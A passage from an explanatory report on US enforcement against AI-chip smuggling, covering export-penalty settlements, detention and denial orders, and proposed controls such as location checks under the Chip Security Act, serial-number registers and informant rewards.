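Recent settlements show how much discretion the guidelines leave. In November 2024, the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries agreed to pay $500,000 over 74 shipments of wafers, worth $17.1 million, to a Chinese company on the Entity List. GlobalFoundries had reported the shipments itself and blamed a data-entry error. The penalty was about 2.9 per cent of the goods' value. At the same rate, the penalty for a $30 million shipment would be roughly $880,000.

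TE Connectivity, which makes connectors and sensors, paid far more in proportion to the value of its shipments. In August 2024 it settled for $5.8 million over 79 shipments worth $1.74 million in total. The goods were ordinary parts, such as wires and circuit-board connectors, but the buyers had links to Chinese military programmes. TE also disclosed the violations voluntarily, but BIS alleged that some employees in China had hidden the customers' identities. The penalty could exceed twice the value of the goods because the maximum for such small shipments was the fixed sum per violation.

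At the high end of the penalty range, Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. That was roughly twice what the equipment was worth.

None of these three settlements was based on a false EAR99 code. The FLIR settlement did involve EAR99, but the allegation concerned what FLIR told officials while seeking that status. The GlobalFoundries settlement is probably the best guide to how BIS would treat a company that entered the wrong code by accident and reported it. A company that shipped GPUs described as adapters would have much less reason to expect leniency.

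### Detention, forfeiture and denial orders

BIS agents can detain or seize goods they believe somebody is about to export illegally. Detention is temporary and does not change who owns the goods. It lets agents establish what the goods are and ask the owner to explain the transaction.

In New Jersey, that request created a problem for the people who wanted the GPUs back. A second Colorado company had already claimed the goods in a legal demand letter. On 3 June 2025, BIS sent a detention notice to a man who worked for a China-based law firm and had introduced himself as that company's lawyer. The planning described above allegedly followed over the next few days.

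Forfeiture permanently transfers property to the government. After a conviction under the Export Control Reform Act, a court can order the defendant to give up the goods and the proceeds of the crime. The government can also bring a civil forfeiture case against the property itself without convicting anyone, which is useful when the owner is a shell company or lives abroad. Money can be harder to recover than hardware because it may have left the country. In Sun's case, EconoTimes reports that two accounts at Taishin Bank are frozen.

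A denial order bars a person or company from taking part in exports subject to the EAR. If BIS believes a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company. BIS can also include a longer order in a settlement and suspend that order as long as the company complies. Seagate accepted a suspended five-year order in 2023, along with a $300 million penalty, over hard drives sold to Huawei. After certain convictions, including for smuggling, BIS can deny export privileges for up to ten years.

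For a legitimate electronics company, a denial order can be worse than a fine. The order covers even goods correctly classified as EAR99, and it bars other companies from helping the denied party obtain or export them. It has less effect on a shell company, because the people behind it can register another one. BIS can extend an order to related companies and individuals, but it has to identify them first.

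## Measures that rely less on the exporter's word

Most checks on a shipment start with what the exporter declares. Lawmakers, researchers and chipmakers have suggested checks that start with information from the chip itself, sales records or people who handled the boxes. Most of these target chips that are declared correctly on export and diverted later, so some would do little about a GPU declared as an "adapter".

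The table gives each measure's status on 8 December 2026 and its likely effect on such a GPU.

| Measure | Status | Would it expose the GPU? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's monitoring software | voluntary | only if whoever has the GPU installs it |
| Location checks under the Chip Security Act | in a defence bill, not yet law | possibly, once the GPU is running and connected |
| A licence to operate each GPU | planned bill | the GPU might not run at all |
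| Register of serial numbers | optional in the June text of the Act | later, if the register includes sales inside the United States |
| Random return requests | research proposal | later, on the same condition |
| Reporting by sellers, resale conditions | a few rules in force; otherwise proposals or private contracts | sometimes, if the seller follows up |
| ECCN or special tariff code in every filing | idea, not in the June text of the Act | no, but the false filing would be easier to prove or notice |
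| Rewards for informants | Senate bill from 2025 | yes, possibly before the GPU leaves |

### Working out where a chip is

Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. In a location check, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with its key, and the server verifies the signature and measures how long the reply took. Relabelling does not affect the check, because the reply from a GPU in a SANDKYAN box would still identify it as a particular Nvidia chip.

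The time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometres from it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

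A slow reply proves much less, because a reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a chip just across the border in Malaysia on a congested network. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) simulated location checks over ordinary 5G mobile connections and found that replies took between 27 and 57 milliseconds even without tampering, which leaves the chip's location uncertain by about 3,000 kilometres. Their own design, which so far exists only in simulation, puts a 5G radio inside the GPU's package and reduces the spread to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres.

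Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a simpler system using the internet and existing chips would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. At the top of that range, running the system for a year would cost slightly more than Hsu paid for his first 60 baseboards. The estimate doesn't include staff to investigate suspicious results. Avellar and Grunewald accept that operators could distort the timing, and suggest placing many servers near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a specific site. They still rate the method's effectiveness as high, compared with low for document checks.

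The check works only after someone installs a chip and connects it to a network, which is its biggest limitation for misclassified chips. It would not have detected the GPUs while they sat in boxes in New Jersey. It might have exposed them if they had gone online in a Chinese data centre, but by then the export would have been complete.

A chip may fail to connect for innocent reasons, such as having been replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, 4,500 of every million exported chips would stop connecting each year through replacement alone.

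Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, could do part of this. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could show which country a chip is in. But customers choose whether to use it, and someone who has bought smuggled GPUs has no reason to install it. Rajaraman and colleagues also point out that the operator can disable or remove it. An honest company might still use it to notice missing chips.

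### The Chip Security Act

The best-known attempt to make such checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 and led in the House by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the indictment of Super Micro's co-founder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

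Supporters then tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. The measures will become law only if both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

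The details below come from the June version of the bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), and negotiators may have changed them since. The Commerce Department would study the options, report to Congress within 210 days and propose rules within 270. Within a year, it would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported products in 3A090, 4A090 and the ".z" paragraphs, so the deadline would be December 2027 if the president signed the bill in December 2026.

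Instead of a location check, Commerce could accept periodic audits at the user's site, or statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, says audits would accommodate data centres deliberately kept offline. Audits would do little about misclassification, though, because auditors would visit the approved destination, and a GPU exported as an "adapter" doesn't have one.

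The June text also does not direct Commerce to apply any of these requirements to chips inside the United States, where Hsu bought his GPUs in an ordinary domestic sale. The requirements would begin when the GPUs left the country, and an exporter who misdescribes them to hide what they are is unlikely to comply. Location checks would therefore catch such GPUs only if Nvidia built the checks into every chip, including those for American customers. Nvidia may find it simpler to write one version of its software, but the June text would not require it to.

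The text also leaves out chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so an RTX 4090 would not need a security mechanism even though it falls under 3A090.a. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the servers in the EarthMade case contained RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s as well as A100s and H100s, so the Act might have covered only some of them.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March version for being slow, since it gives Commerce a year instead of the original 180 days. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, also argues that "periodic" inspections give a company time to move things before the auditors arrive. The March version required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of prohibited countries, but the June version weakens this to "may include".

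Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Foster was considering a similar plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

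Rajaraman and colleagues show how this could work. In their scheme, a GPU computes only while it has a short-lived "lease", which it renews by passing a location check. If it fails a check or loses its connection, it stops when the lease runs out. A GPU that was exported as an "adapter" and never reported its location would therefore be useless. But the scheme needs new hardware and a private 5G cell at every approved site, and a fault could interrupt an honest customer's work. The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require anything like this.

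### Registers and return requests

A register of serial numbers would record who owns each chip and where it should be. The manufacturer would enter the chip at the first sale, each later seller would record the new owner, and inspectors could compare the register with what they found. BIS already requires something similar of foreign data centres in its "validated end user" programme, which can receive chips without individual licences. Avellar and Grunewald explain that these data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

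The June text would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a register of exported chips, with their locations and users. Rehman thinks the register should be compulsory. For misclassified chips, it matters more whether the register includes domestic sales. A register of declared exports would have had no entry for the "adapters". A register that began with the first sale would have shown Hao Global as the owner of 60 baseboards, and BIS could have asked to see them.

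Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick chip serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Staff would check the chips and return them. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation.

This needs few requests. If a fifth of a customer's chips are missing, ten random requests have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If all are missing, one request is enough. Avellar and Grunewald propose this for chips abroad, but the same arithmetic applies to a customer in Texas.

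Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so the researchers suggest starting with Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Owners would be without a chip for a few days unless BIS lent them a replacement. Staff would also have to watch for copied serial numbers, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case show. A chip's cryptographic key is much harder to fake than a sticker, though checking it means switching the chip on and takes longer.

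A register would let investigators identify the last recorded buyer once somebody had opened a shipment and found an intact serial number on the hardware. It wouldn't stop a falsely declared shipment at the port, because an officer who thinks a box contains adapters has no reason to look up a GPU's serial number.

### What sellers know after the sale

Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller resells their products, unless they knew that the reseller planned to divert them. Caro (2026) argues in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that Nvidia "grew rich without knowing where its chips went".

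Some existing reporting rules apply elsewhere in the supply chain. Chip factories, for example, must send BIS quarterly reports on certain companies that design chips. An August 2025 version of the Chip Security Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have required holders of chip export licences or other authorisations to notify BIS. Someone who ships GPUs as EAR99 has never applied for a licence, so that duty would mostly fall on honest exporters.

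A seller's contract can restrict resale by domestic customers. The buyer agrees not to resell the chips without permission and to prove on request that it still has them, and the seller can refuse further orders if the buyer breaks either promise. Hsu paid the deposit on his second order more than seven weeks after the first 60 baseboards had left the country. With such a contract, the seller could have asked to see those baseboards before accepting the deposit.

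The condition works only if the seller is willing to enforce it. In the Flying Tiger case, the servers allegedly reached China despite a similar promise. Enforcement becomes harder with each resale. Nvidia has a few large distributors, but they supply many small resellers around the world, and a manufacturer may have no contract with the company that finally ships the goods. Sellers that impose such conditions also risk losing customers to less demanding competitors, which is an argument for making the conditions compulsory for all sellers.

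### Changing the export filing

The simplest reform would be to require every exporter to fill in the ECCN field with a control list code or "EAR99". BIS already advises freight forwarders to enter one or the other. This would not expose a disguised GPU by itself, because the filing system would still accept a false "EAR99". But the exporter would have to make a specific false statement instead of leaving the field blank, which would help prosecutors, and a forwarder would have to ask for the code.

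Typing the code would take very little time. Suppose 5 million filings a year now leave the field blank. At ten seconds each, filling it in would take about 14,000 hours a year. If one exporter in ten also needed 20 minutes to find the code, that would add about 167,000 hours. These numbers are invented, but they show that most of the burden would come from classifying the goods, which exporters are already supposed to do.

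The United States could create a dedicated tariff code for AI chips, boards and servers. Most countries share the first six digits of a tariff code, but the United States can add its own categories in the last four. Trade statistics would then show how many declared AI products went to Malaysia or Singapore. Smugglers would still use the code for adapters. But once correctly declared GPU boards had their own code, few items under the general code for computer parts would cost $180,000 each, so a disguised baseboard would stand out more.

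Nvidia might object that the statistics would reveal its sales by country, since it dominates the market. A tariff category would also probably include some uncontrolled chips, because customs codes describe what a product is, while whether 3A090 covers a chip depends on its calculated speed and density.

### Paying informants

Warehouse workers, drivers and bookkeepers may see that a description is false before the goods leave, as in the Houston case. A reward would give them a reason to report it.

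In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a programme at BIS to reward informants. An informant whose tip led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 per cent of it, and the bill would protect informants from retaliation. It does not appear to have become law, and it is not one of the three chip measures that Shepardson and Freifeld describe in the defence bill. The Treasury has a similar programme for breaches of sanctions and anti-money-laundering rules, but it does not directly cover breaches of the Export Control Reform Act.

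The sponsors expect fines to pay for the programme, so there would be nothing to share if a shell company never paid its fine. Basing rewards on the value of seized goods would work better in such cases. One per cent of the value of the New Jersey equipment would have been about $300,000.

Rewards also attract useless tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants for more than a decade, received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. BIS has far fewer investigators to sort through tips. It could reduce the problem by asking informants for photographs, shipping papers or serial numbers, which someone who has seen a relabelled GPU can often provide.

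Of the measures considered here, a whistleblower reward probably has the best chance of catching a false description before export. It needs one person in the operation who is willing to report the scheme for the reward, but no new chips or cooperation from the exporter.

### The dispute over tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, is the main industry opponent of the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100s.

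The prototypes are good evidence that the measurement is possible, but much weaker evidence of how many false alarms a million chips would produce. Trade associations therefore have a point in wanting tests at "global deployment scale" before any requirement. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because companies are unlikely to deploy the technology worldwide before they have to. A trial in a few high-risk countries would be a reasonable compromise, and the June text would allow Commerce to vary the requirements by region.

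Security and privacy concerns are harder to dismiss. New software on a chip can have flaws that attackers exploit, and a central record of chip locations would be valuable to spies. A timing check can show roughly where a chip is without revealing what it is computing, but some customers may not trust that. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. The June text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, physical changes to chips or anything that would meaningfully weaken their cybersecurity.

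Distrust could also reduce sales if foreign customers choose chips that Washington cannot track. Beijing has its own reasons to oppose the measures, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that it did so in July. Under the June text, Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available without them. Supporters think tracking could increase sales. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), presents tracking as a way to allow larger and faster shipments to more countries.

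A more basic objection is that hardware controls do little to slow China's AI, so enforcing them better would achieve little. Chinese companies can buy domestic chips and write software that needs less computing power. Until the November rule, they could also rent American chips abroad with few restrictions. FDD Action, which lobbies for the Act, disagrees, and its *Action Alert* (2026) says that smuggled chips power Chinese AI models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

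The smuggling suggests that buyers value the chips highly, but it doesn't show how much slower China's progress would be without them. Estimates of the number smuggled in 2024 range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If the true number is near 10,000, an expensive tracking system would be hard to justify by its effect on China's AI alone, but if it is several hundred thousand, a system that caught even a small share could remove tens of thousands of chips.
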